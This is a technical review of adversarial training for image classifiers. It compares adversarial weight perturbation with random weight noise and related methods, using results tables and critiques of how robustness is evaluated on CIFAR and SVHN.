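Random noise has almost no effect at any size in AWP's useful range. Tuning its size over four orders of magnitude didn't make it effective, because noise began to flatten the loss landscape at roughly the size at which it began to stop the network from learning. A useful size could still lie between 0.3 and 0.6, an interval whose interior Wu and colleagues don't discuss. The curvature effect of noise grows with the square of its length, so it quadruples over that interval.

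### How much AWP gains

The table gives Wu and colleagues' results for a PreAct ResNet-18 on three datasets, averaged over five runs. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 | 84.56 |
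| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 | 81.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 27.22 | 20.82 | 56.33 | 54.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 54.19 | 54.39 |
| SVHN | Plain | 53.36 | 44.49 | 92.18 | 89.85 |
| SVHN | AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 93.85 | 92.59 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP adds 10.3 points at the last checkpoint but only 2.6 at the best one. Most of the larger gain comes from preventing the late decline, which early stopping also avoids. On SVHN, however, AWP still loses more than three points between the best checkpoint and the last. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) also describes AWP as reducing robust overfitting but not preventing it.

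The gain on CIFAR-10 came with a drop of about 3.5 points in clean accuracy, but the method doesn't always cause a drop. Clean accuracy rose on SVHN, and it rose slightly on CIFAR-10 when Wu and colleagues switched to an attack that limits the total length of the image change instead of the change to each pixel. Under that attack, the best robust accuracy rose from 69.15% to 72.69%.

A gain of 2.6 points at the best checkpoint is small in absolute terms, but neither random noise nor the usual regularizers achieved it. Wu and colleagues tried two penalties on large weights, cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. All four reduced the late decline, ending between 47.4% and 50.4%, compared with 44.4% for plain training. None improved the best checkpoint by more than a tenth of a point.

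The value of γ used for AWP is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues list the same CIFAR-10 results under γ = 0.01 in one experiment and γ = 0.005 in another. This probably matters little, since AWP works across that range.

PGD can flatter a network, so the AutoAttack results carry more weight. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on WideResNets, which are larger networks, trained with and without AWP at γ = 0.005:

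| Training method | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 3.13 |
| Pre-training | 54.92% | 57.39% | 2.47 |
| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% | 0.52 |

TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. Pre-training starts from a network trained on other data, and RST adds 500,000 unlabeled images and uses another network to label them. AWP improved every method's robustness under AutoAttack, so its gains don't come only from making PGD less effective. It also raised TRADES's clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.36%. The robustness gain was smallest for RST, perhaps because the extra images had already narrowed the robust generalization gap.

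### How exact the worst case must be

AWP's objective is defined by the worst perturbation within the size limit, but the method seems to need only a rough uphill direction. Wu and colleagues computed the perturbation with 1, 5 and 10 ascent steps and got almost the same robust accuracy each time. They divided the permitted length among the steps, so the extra steps could correct the direction without making the perturbation longer.

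They also tried repeating the procedure two or three times, attacking the images again at the perturbed weights and then recomputing the weight perturbation. This brought little improvement for much more computation. Measuring the perturbation's size with a different norm made almost no difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a longer search can find much worse perturbations in ordinary training. If the same is true in adversarial training, AWP evidently doesn't need them.

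The size of the perturbation matters much more than the accuracy of the search. Both plain AWP and its TRADES version clearly improved robust accuracy for γ between 0.001 and 0.005. At γ = 0.02, AWP gave the flattest landscape and the smallest robust generalization gap of the settings Wu and colleagues plotted, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random perturbations failed in the same way at γ = 0.6 and above. Either method can flatten the landscape so much that the network no longer learns enough.

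AWP has a range of sizes in which it flattens the loss landscape before it interferes with learning, but random noise showed no such range. This is probably because noise must be much larger to have the same effect, which adds a large random error to each gradient.

These ablations all use directions that follow the gradient closely, so they leave a wide range between AWP and pure noise untested. Wu and colleagues didn't try partly aligned directions, such as a mixture of gradient and noise, or the gradient from a different batch of images. Such tests could show how closely AWP's perturbations need to follow the gradient.

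### Which images should set the direction

AWP computes its direction from every attacked image in the batch. Yu, Han and colleagues asked whether all of those images help in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022). Their method, abbreviated RWP, is easy to confuse with random weight perturbation, but it uses gradient ascent throughout, and their experiments include no random noise.

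They sorted attacked CIFAR-10 images by loss and trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with a weight perturbation computed from one loss range at a time. Perturbations computed from low-loss images were enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Perturbations computed from high-loss images did not suppress it and lowered robust accuracy.

Yu and colleagues built their method on this result. At each ascent step, they include only the images whose loss is at or below a threshold $c_{\min}$:

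$$v \leftarrow v + \nabla_v \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\; \ell_i \le c_{\min}} \ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i), \qquad \ell_i = \ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i).$$

They then rescale $v$ to length $\gamma\lVert w\rVert$ and check which images are still below the threshold. The process stops after ten steps, or sooner if no images remain. The weight update still uses every image in the batch, so the selection affects only the perturbation.

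The threshold is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For the usual cross-entropy loss, that corresponds to a probability of $e^{-1.7}$, or about 18%, for the correct class, compared with 10% for an even guess among ten classes. "Low loss" is therefore a broad category, and the rule mainly excludes images the network gets badly wrong. For CIFAR-100, the threshold is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%, compared with 1% for an even guess.

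Leaving those images out may help because of how cross-entropy depends on the correct class's score. The slope of the loss with respect to that score has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This magnitude is 0.9 for an image with $p = 0.1$ but only 0.05 for one with $p = 0.95$. Images that the network gets wrong can therefore dominate AWP's direction, and because the perturbation has a fixed length, it then does little to disturb the fit to the other images.

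On the PreAct ResNet-18, the selection raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under PGD-20 from AWP's 55.54% to 58.55%, and the last checkpoint's from 54.64% to 58.01%. Yu and colleagues' own AWP runs came within 0.2 points of those Wu and colleagues reported, confirming the original gain. On CIFAR-100, the selection added only 0.3 points to the best checkpoint's accuracy.

AutoAttack gives a more modest picture:

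| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.52% | 55.47% | 52.18% |
| With AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 53.63% |
| With AWP on low-loss images | 86.86% | 62.87% | 54.61% |

The selection adds 4.3 points to AWP under PGD-20 but only 1.0 under AutoAttack. PGD-100 gives the same 62.87% as PGD-20, so weak optimization by PGD-20 doesn't explain the difference. Under C&W, an attack with a different loss function, the gain is only 0.8 points. The difference probably arises because PGD's standard loss gives it poor gradients on these networks, the problem that Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to expose. The improvement with TRADES held up better, with accuracy under AutoAttack rising from 55.32% to 57.20%.

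The loss-range experiment gives further evidence that direction matters. The perturbations all had the same size limit, and each pointed in a direction that increased the loss on some images, but only those that increased it on low-loss images stopped robust overfitting. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) also attributes AWP's effect to preventing the network from fitting low-loss examples. In that study, AWP gave better clean and robust accuracy than temporal ensembling, which trains a network partly on an average of its own earlier predictions.

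The threshold also affects when the weights are perturbed, which makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to direction. Early in training, most attacked images have losses above 1.7, so the network trains with little or no weight perturbation. Perturbation becomes common only later, when robust overfitting is a danger. Yu and colleagues varied the threshold from zero, equivalent to plain training, to infinity, equivalent to AWP. Robust accuracy peaked at 1.7, but each change of threshold altered both the images used and the timing. Comparing against random noise applied under the same rule would show how much of the improvement comes from direction.

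Yu and colleagues also conclude that training doesn't need the worst-case perturbation, but they replace it with the worst case for a chosen subset of images, so their conclusion offers little support for random noise. Unlike Wu and colleagues' version, their method improved with additional ascent steps, and robust accuracy rose until about the seventh. This may be because the method repeatedly checks which images remain below the threshold.

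Other results suggest that the strength of the attack on the images matters as well as the choice of images. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) computed the weight perturbation from images attacked with twice the limit used in training. Using the standard limit for this step lowered every measure of performance. Doubling the limit raises the images' losses, but this need not conflict with Yu and colleagues' preference for low-loss images. The larger attack makes every image harder, whereas a perturbation computed from high-loss images concentrates on those that the network already misclassifies.

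### Weaknesses in the noise comparison

Wu and colleagues tested AWP on several datasets and networks, but they compared it with noise only for one network on CIFAR-10. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* complained that the paper tested only CIFAR-10 and a single network, which seems too harsh for the whole paper but is true of the noise experiment. The noise results appear only as plotted curves, and Wu and colleagues don't specify the noise distribution or which checkpoint the curves describe. The checkpoint matters because a method could leave the best checkpoint unchanged and still reduce the late decline, as cutout and mixup did.

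There is no AutoAttack result for noise either. PGD and AutoAttack can give very different accuracies for networks trained with weight perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports ten CIFAR-100 runs of TRADES with AWP at each of two settings. Average accuracy at the two settings was 28.8% and 31.8% under PGD-10, but only 10.1% and 16.2% under AutoAttack. Those runs are an extreme case, but AWP's advantage over plain adversarial training on the WideResNet also shrank, from 2.0 points under PGD-20 to 1.4 under AutoAttack, and its advantage over noise could shrink too.

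More important, Wu and colleagues tested only the simplest form of noise. Large noise failed in their experiment because the network couldn't fit its training data. Li and colleagues counter this problem by mixing in the gradient at the unperturbed weights, which let them use larger noise in ordinary training. It is unknown whether this would also make a range of noise sizes useful in adversarial training, and Wu and colleagues' result doesn't rule it out.

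Wu and colleagues also do not describe a schedule for the noise. Constant noise at γ = 0.6 disturbs the network from the first epoch, long before robust overfitting begins. Their plain run reached its best checkpoint at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. Noise that stayed small until then would leave early learning intact and act only during robust overfitting. AWP also ran without a schedule, so the comparison was formally fair, but a method that needs such large perturbations would probably benefit more from one.

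Scaling noise by layer may also make it too large for filters with unusually small weights. If a filter's weights are a tenth of the typical size for its layer, and the noise follows AWP's per-layer limit and spreads evenly over the layer, then at γ = 0.6 the noise on that filter is about six times as large as the filter. An ascent step at γ = 0.005 can tolerate much larger differences in filter size. Noise scaled to each filter might therefore do less damage for the same flattening effect. Jacobson and colleagues describe a variant by Li and colleagues that uses past gradients to set the noise for each filter.

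All these weaknesses concern how well noise could perform at its best, so they don't cast doubt on the finding that small noise is ineffective or on AWP's gain over plain training. The experiment supports AWP over simple, constant noise, but it doesn't test the best available form of noise.

### A later test with single-step attacks

A later comparison comes from fast adversarial training, which saves computation by attacking each image with one large gradient step, known as FGSM, instead of a series of small ones. This training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the single-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) reported that accuracy against PGD-10, a ten-step attack, fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Robust overfitting, by contrast,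 develops gradually and leaves much of the robustness in place.

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) traces the failure to large weights in the early layers, which let the network defeat the single-step attack without becoming generally robust. The study introduces Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP) to disrupt this reliance. LAP changes AWP in three ways:

- It perturbs early layers most. The size for layer $l$ of $L$ is $\lambda_l = \beta\big(1 - (\ln l/\ln(L+1))^{0.3}\big)$, so the first layer receives the full size $\beta$, the second about a third of it, and the last almost nothing.
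- It leaves each perturbation in the weights instead of removing it after the gradient step, so that perturbations accumulate.
- It computes the image and weight perturbations together from one backward pass, which keeps training fast.

The researchers also tested a version that used random directions instead of the gradient. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with a limit of 16/255 on image perturbations, twice the usual limit, and searched for the best $\beta$ for each method. The results are averages over three runs at the final epoch, without early stopping.

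| Weight perturbation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.67% | 0.00% |
| Original AWP | 88.47% | 0.00% |
| AWP with perturbations left in the weights | 30.00% | 12.53% |
| LAP, gradient direction | 64.83% | 15.69% |
| LAP, random direction | 53.87% | 11.22% |

The gradient direction beat the random one by 4.5 points under AutoAttack and by 11 points on clean images, with standard deviations between runs of 0.3 points or less. This is a cleaner test of direction than comparing noise with original AWP, because the two LAP versions use the same pattern across layers and the researchers tuned the perturbation size separately for each. It also includes an AutoAttack result, which Wu and colleagues' noise comparison lacks.

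Yet random noise did far better here than in the earlier experiment. It prevented the collapse, which original AWP failed to do at any perturbation size tested, and it reached almost three quarters of the robust accuracy that LAP achieved with the gradient. The random version of LAP also came within 1.3 points of the robust accuracy of AWP with accumulating perturbations, and its clean accuracy was much higher. Leaving the perturbations in the weights and concentrating them in the early layers seem to matter more for preventing catastrophic overfitting than following the gradient.

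Pan's measurements suggest one reason original AWP might fail at this task. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average that was still robust to the collapsed network, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. A direction that barely changes the training loss contributes little to its gradient, so AWP would probably move the weights little in that direction. However, these measurements come from plain single-step training without AWP.

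The result may not carry over to standard adversarial training with PGD. The baseline in the single-step experiment collapsed to 0%, so any perturbation that prevented the collapse would look good by comparison. In the same study, PGD-10 training without weight perturbation reached 21.98% under AutoAttack, well above every version in the table. The experiment also left random noise in the weights, whereas the usual noise method removes each draw before the next step. The accumulated noise may account for some of the lost clean accuracy.

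Most later work has developed the two approaches separately. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists random and adversarial weight perturbation under different headings. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares a new method with both AWP and Randomize-AT, a method with random weights. Such a comparison can't isolate the effect of the perturbation's direction, because Randomize-AT also changes how training computes the loss.

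I found no study from 2025 or 2026 that adds a random-noise arm to an AWP experiment in adversarial training, though an appendix could easily contain one. AWP is still used as a baseline. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which is about classifiers that can decline to answer, includes AWP versions of both plain adversarial training and TRADES.

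## Adversarial training methods that rely on random weights

Plain noise failed in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but several papers report higher robust accuracy from random weights without searching for a worst-case perturbation. Whether these results contradict that failure depends on when the noise is present. A trainer can remove the noise after training, which leaves an ordinary network that always gives the same answer for the same image, or have the finished network draw fresh noise whenever it classifies an image. Noise at test time disrupts the attack used to measure robustness, so a network can score higher without being much harder to fool.

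### Noise with a learned scale

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose the amount of noise in each layer. Their method, PNI, replaces each weight $w_i$ in layer $l$ with

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \alpha_l\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_l^2),$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the layer's own weights and $\alpha_l$ is a learned scale that starts at 0.25. If the weights in a layer average roughly zero, $\alpha_l$ is nearly the same as the relative perturbation size γ. Gradient descent adjusts $\alpha_l$ along with the weights, treating each draw of noise as a constant. The training loss gives equal importance to clean and attacked images.

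Noise makes the training images harder to fit, so gradient descent tends to remove it. In ordinary training of a ResNet-20, a small network with about 270,000 weights, the noise scale fell below 0.01 in every layer, and accuracy under PGD-7 was 0%. Rakin and colleagues exempted the scale from weight decay, which would have pushed it toward zero, and, more importantly, kept the noise in the network while PGD altered the training images. The scale then settled between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five layers and at 0.033 or less in the rest. When they turned the noise off during that step, the scale shrank almost to zero in every layer except one, where it diverged to 5.9, and accuracy under PGD-7 was only 18%.

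Rakin and colleagues describe the noise scale as the result of a trade-off, in which more noise weakens the attack but makes clean images harder to classify. The noise therefore persists partly because it interferes with PGD. The noise is concentrated in early layers, which resembles the pattern that LAP imposes by formula, although LAP was designed to prevent a different failure.

They tested each trained network on CIFAR-10 with its noise on and off:

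| ResNet-20 training | Noise at test | Clean | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Noise on weights | On | 84.89% | 45.94% |
| Noise on weights | Off | 85.48% | 31.45% |
| Noise on layer outputs | On | 85.22% | 43.83% |
| Noise on layer outputs | Off | 85.20% | 33.93% |

PNI's reported gain of 6.8 points in robust accuracy over plain adversarial training exists only while the noise is on. With the noise off, PNI is 7.7 points worse. Clean accuracy barely changes when the noise is turned off, so removing it doesn't simply break the network. Training with noise has produced weights that are less robust on their own than those from plain adversarial training.

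Rakin and colleagues trained seven networks of different depths and widths with PNI. With the noise off, six of them were less robust than their counterparts trained without noise, though larger networks lost less robustness. The deepest network, ResNet-56, was more robust than its counterpart, at 41.6% compared with 40.1%. The paper does not compare PNI with AWP, which appeared two years later.

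### Attacking a network that keeps changing

If the network's weights include noise, the gradient that PGD follows depends on the draw, and the network will use a different draw when it classifies the finished image. An attacker who can't predict this draw should look for the image with the highest average loss. Let $x'(v_1)$ be an image built to fool the network under one draw $v_1$, and let $v_2$ be the independent draw used to classify it. Then

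$$\mathbb{E}_{v_1,v_2}\big[\ell(f_{w+v_2}(x'(v_1)), y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\ell(f_{w+v}(x'), y)\big],$$

with both sides keeping the image within the usual limit. The right-hand side is the robust loss of the randomized network. An attack built on a single draw can only underestimate it, however many steps it takes.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes an attacker who computes the gradient under several draws at each step and follows the mean. Averaging helps PGD considerably because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose the noise adds a Gaussian error to each pixel's gradient, with a standard deviation three times the size of the true average gradient. One draw then gives the correct sign for 63% of pixels. Averaging 20 draws divides the error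 by about 4.5 and gives the correct sign for 93%.

The number of draws needed depends on the defense. *Hierarchical Random Switching* used 10 because more brought no significant gain. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a different randomized defense and found that going from 5 draws to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 6 points at an image perturbation limit of 1/255, and by about 19 points at limits from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered it by 6.3 points. An evaluator therefore has to keep adding draws until accuracy stops falling.

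Rakin and colleagues argued that PNI's gain didn't come from misleading gradients. When they ran PGD for up to 100 steps, accuracy stopped falling after about 40 and stayed above that of plain adversarial training. But extra steps don't replace averaging the gradient over the random noise within each step. They also reported that ZOO, a black-box attack that uses only the network's outputs, succeeded on 58% of 200 test images for PNI, compared with nearly 80% for a plainly trained network. This isn't conclusive either, because ZOO estimates the gradient by comparing outputs for slightly different images, and noise in the weights corrupts those comparisons too.

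*Learn2Perturb* (2020) tested two methods with random weights on CIFAR-10, using an attack that averages over 80 random draws per step. Robust accuracy was 48.65% for PNI and 51.19% for Adv-BNN, so PNI clearly doesn't collapse under this attack. It is less clear whether PNI still improves on plain adversarial training, because that comparison requires a network of the same design, trained without the noise and tested under a comparable attack. Wu and colleagues' plain adversarial training reached 52.79% under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint, but the network and training recipe may have differed.

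### Constrained random weights

*Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, Dong and Xu, 2023) reported much larger gains. Its method, Constrained Trainable Random Weight (CTRW), inserts random weights near the start of the network and multiplies the values entering a convolutional layer by them, element by element. Each random weight is $\mu + \sigma\delta$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are learned during training and $\delta$ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. The network's other weights stay fixed after training.

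As with PNI, the noise tends to disappear. When Ma and colleagues left $\sigma$ unconstrained, most of its values shrank almost to zero. They therefore kept the sum of all the values above a lower limit, about 1,000 for CIFAR images. They chose this limit to make the gradients from two draws point in dissimilar directions, so that an image built to fool one draw would be unlikely to fool the next. They also derived an upper limit of about 2,400, above which the noise harms accuracy on clean images.

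For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Test | Baseline | CTRW |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.84% | 83.69% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.70% | 66.49% |
| PGD-20 | 52.16% | 69.48% |
| AutoAttack | 47.69% | 73.56% |
| DeepFool | 0.35% | 82.45% |

The AutoAttack gain is 25.87 points. Even with a larger network and extra images, AWP reached only 60.05% in Wu and colleagues' AutoAttack comparison.

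CTRW's accuracy rises from FGSM to PGD-20 to AutoAttack, which is a warning sign because each attack should be stronger than the last. The baseline's accuracy falls in that order. Rakin and colleagues list a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one as a sign of misleading gradients. CTRW shows this sign, but PNI does not, with an accuracy of 54.48% under FGSM and 45.94% under PGD-7.

The test procedure explains much of this. Ma and colleagues drew the random weights once, ran the whole attack against that draw, and then drew new weights to classify the result. Every step of the attack therefore optimized the image against a different network from the one that classified it. This also explains why accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 69% for every attack from 10 to 100 PGD steps, a result they presented as evidence of robustness.

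The effect is strongest for DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the classification, so its images sit just past the boundary between two classes. A new draw of the weights moves the boundary and puts most of the images back on the correct side. AutoAttack probably has a milder version of the same problem, because some of its component attacks also stop once the sampled network misclassifies the image.

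In *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints*, Ma, Dong and Xu (2023) retrained the ResNet-18 and adapted one attack, PGD, to draw new random weights at every step. The gain over the baseline fell to 6.8 points, and accuracy was 13.4 points lower than before. These two figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, because subtracting 13.4 from 69.48% leaves 56.08%, which is only 3.9 points above the baseline's 52.16%. The baseline or the attack settings may have changed.

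Even this attack used one draw of the weights per step and took a full-sized step along each noisy gradient. It is called EOT in the supplement, but it doesn't average several gradients before each step. There is also no adapted version of AutoAttack, so the remaining gain could shrink further. CTRW reached 77.73% against Square Attack, compared with 54.68% for the baseline, but this doesn't rule out a smaller gain. Square Attack keeps a change only if the output looks worse for the defender, and random weights can make it look worse by chance.

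When Ma and colleagues placed the random weights on the convolution filters themselves, which is closest to perturbing the network's ordinary weights, accuracy under PGD-20 was 55.34% and clean accuracy dropped to 68.11%. When they trained CTRW on clean images only, accuracy under PGD-20 was 3.44%, even with the attack that doesn't average, so random weights add little robustness without adversarial training. Neither the paper nor its supplement compares CTRW with AWP.

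### Turning the noise into a penalty

Two other methods leave a deterministic network at test time, so an attacker has no noise to average over. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$ to the weights in TRADES's penalty, which compares the outputs on a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$. Because $\sigma$ is the same in every layer, the noise's size relative to the weights, γ, varies by layer. It would be 0.5 where weights typically have magnitude 0.02, and 0.1 where they have magnitude 0.1.

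The update doesn't use a random draw of $u$. Jin and colleagues instead expand the network's output around the unperturbed weights. Writing $g_x$ for the output on image $x$ and $J_x$ for its table of derivatives with respect to the weights, the expansion to first order is

$$g_x(w+u) \approx g_x(w) + J_x u.$$

A simplified version, which measures the difference between outputs by squared distance, shows how noise becomes a penalty:

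$$\mathbb{E}_u\big\lVert (g_x - g_{x'}) + (J_x - J_{x'})u \big\rVert^2 = \lVert g_x - g_{x'}\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J_x - J_{x'}\rVert^2.$$

The extra term is small when a change in the weights affects the outputs on clean and attacked images in the same way. The method penalizes differences between these effects, and another term penalizes differences in the second derivatives. In practice, the penalties use cross-entropy and sums of derivatives to save computation.

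Jin and colleagues justify separating the terms with an inequality derived from convexity. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this inequality, since squared distance is convex but violates it. The penalties are therefore better described as inspired by noise than as exactly equivalent to it.

The strength of the penalties also no longer depends on the noise. In the simplified formula, $\sigma = 0.01$ would give the penalty a weight of only 0.0001. Jin and colleagues set the weight by hand, to 0.3 for the first-order penalty alone, or to 0.2 and 0.1 when they used both. The formulas differ too much to compare these numbers directly, but setting the weight by hand lets a trainer strengthen the penalty without adding the random error that comes with large noise.

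On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two penalties raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.0% to 54.2% and its clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.98%. The gain was 1.4 points for MobileNetV2 but only 0.1 for VGG16. Accuracy also depended on the strength of the penalties. On a PreAct ResNet-18, five increasing strengths from 0.05 to 0.4 gave AutoAttack accuracies of 48.4%, 49.7%, 50.3%, 48.9% and 49.6%. Because accuracy shifted by up to 1.4 points between neighboring settings, a one-point gain on a single network is weak evidence, though the gains recur across datasets.

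### Penalizing correlated weights

Second-order statistics optimization (S2O) is further removed from noise. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, began with a PAC-Bayes bound like the one behind AWP. Such bounds usually assume that the noise on each weight is independent. They allowed correlations within a layer, collected in a matrix $R$, and found that the bound gets tighter as the correlations shrink. A simple measure of their total size is

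$$\lVert R\rVert_F^2 = k + \sum_{i \ne j} r_{ij}^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of rows in $R$ and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the noise on weights $i$ and $j$.

To estimate $R$, S2O uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the center of a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian for a large layer would take terabytes to store, so S2O approximates it with two smaller matrices, one describing the values that enter the layer and one describing the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's output before activation. S2O keeps only the matrix for the incoming values, inverts and normalizes it, and penalizes the size of the resulting entries on both clean and attacked images.

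Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) state in *S2O*, an extended version of the work, that they computed this penalty only for the last layer in their experiments. In practice, S2O therefore discourages overlap among the features that the last layer uses to choose a class. The penalty is derived from a model of noisy weights, but training never adds noise to the weights, so S2O's success or failure is weak evidence about random weight perturbation.

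On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, S2O raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.77% to 55.11%. Under AutoAttack, the gain was about half as large, from 47.1% to 48.3%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.41% to 83.65%. The robust generalization gap narrowed from 9.6 points to 6.4, mostly because test accuracy rose.

Those results used a penalty strength of 0.1. At 0.3, accuracy under PGD-20 was still about 1.5 points higher than with plain adversarial training, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.6 points lower. Only the smaller penalty strengths improved accuracy under both attacks.

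The 2026 version adds a tighter bound and tests on newer networks. S2O raised the AutoAttack accuracy of two vision transformers by 0.6 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, and by 2.2 and 3.4 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For a WideResNet that had trained on a million generated images, fine-tuning with S2O raised accuracy from 61.0% to 61.4%.

### The penalties and AWP

Both penalties are tested as alternatives to AWP and in combination with it. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with TRADES as the base method. "Taylor" refers to the penalties from randomized adversarial training.

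| Penalty, network and dataset | TRADES | With penalty | With AWP | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 54.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| Taylor, WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 28.6% | 30.2% |
| Taylor, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 46.5% |
| Taylor, MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% |
| S2O, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
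| S2O, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 52.7% | 54.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| S2O, WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 29.9% |

AWP alone beats the penalty alone in every row except MobileNetV2, where they are practically tied. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, AWP adds 3.2 points to TRADES and the Taylor penalties add 1.2.

Adding the penalty to AWP helps in six of the seven rows. The exception is S2O on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, where accuracy falls by 0.3 points under AutoAttack but rises by 1.5 under PGD-20. For the Taylor penalties on the same architecture and dataset, the combined gain of 4.4 points equals the sum of the separate gains. If the penalties and AWP flattened the loss in the same way, the combined gain would probably be smaller than that sum. The result suggests that they work in partly different ways, although gains this small can't establish it.

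### Where the gains come from

None of these results contradicts the finding that plain noise fails. Wu and colleagues removed the noise before testing, and the closest equivalent here is PNI with its noise switched off, which also failed on most networks. It did so even though PNI could learn a different noise scale for each layer, which their method could not. However, PNI's training favored scales that worked with the noise on, so scales chosen for the noise-free network might do better.

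PNI's gain with the noise on comes from randomness at test time. Some of it may be real, since averaging over the noise can produce a smoother classifier that is harder to attack, but the available tests don't separate that benefit from the difficulty of attacking a network whose weights keep changing. For CTRW, the evidence more clearly suggests that the gain came from a weak attack. Redrawing the weights at each attack step removed most of the reported gain, and an attack that properly averages over the random weights could remove more.

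The gains from the Taylor penalties and S2O are smaller but more trustworthy, because AutoAttack is run against a fixed network. They come from added penalties, which act on the weights through an ordinary gradient. S2O uses no noise. The Taylor method uses one noise draw per batch while PGD alters the training images, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this noise without the penalties. They also didn't train with noise of the same size drawn directly at each update. That run would show whether the penalties work because they capture the effect of noise without its random error, or because they regularize the network in a way that noise would not.

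## What measurements on trained networks show

Both kinds of weight perturbation aim to flatten the robust loss, so measuring flatness in trained networks may help explain why AWP works better than random noise. If worst-case flatness correlates with robustness more strongly than average-case flatness does, that would support searching for the worst direction. Otherwise, AWP's advantage probably comes from something else, such as how efficiently it flattens the loss.

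### Loss-surface plots

Wu and colleagues used loss-surface plots to motivate AWP. They drew a random direction $d$, scaled it to match the magnitude of each filter, and plotted the robust loss $\rho(w+\alpha d)$ at different distances $\alpha$. A steep curve means that a random change in the weights raises the robust loss a lot. Ten random directions gave curves of similar shape.

In a run of plain adversarial training, loss curves plotted every 20 epochs were flat until the best checkpoint, and the robust generalization gap was small. After that checkpoint, the curves became steeper and the gap widened. The same happened with other networks, datasets and learning-rate schedules. Training methods with smaller gaps also had flatter curves.

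All of these directions were random, so the evidence for AWP, a worst-case method, was an average-case measurement. This doesn't count against AWP, which may be an effective way to flatten the loss on average. But Wu and colleagues also used random directions to show that AWP flattens the loss, so they didn't show whether it does so in the adversarial directions it trains against.

### Two measures of flatness

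Stutz, Hein and Schiele addressed this question in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They found plots an unreliable guide. Training with small batches, for example, improved robustness without making the curves look flatter. They therefore defined two numerical measures:

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_v[\rho(w+v)] - \rho(w), \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \max_v \rho(w+v) - \rho(w),$$

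where every layer's perturbation satisfies $\lVert v_l\rVert \le \gamma\lVert w_l\rVert$. Here $\rho$ is the robust loss on test images, with a new attack on the images after each change to the weights. Subtracting $\rho(w)$ removes the network's starting loss. Lower values mean a flatter loss, and the relative limit keeps both measures the same when a rescaling of whole layers leaves the network's output unchanged.

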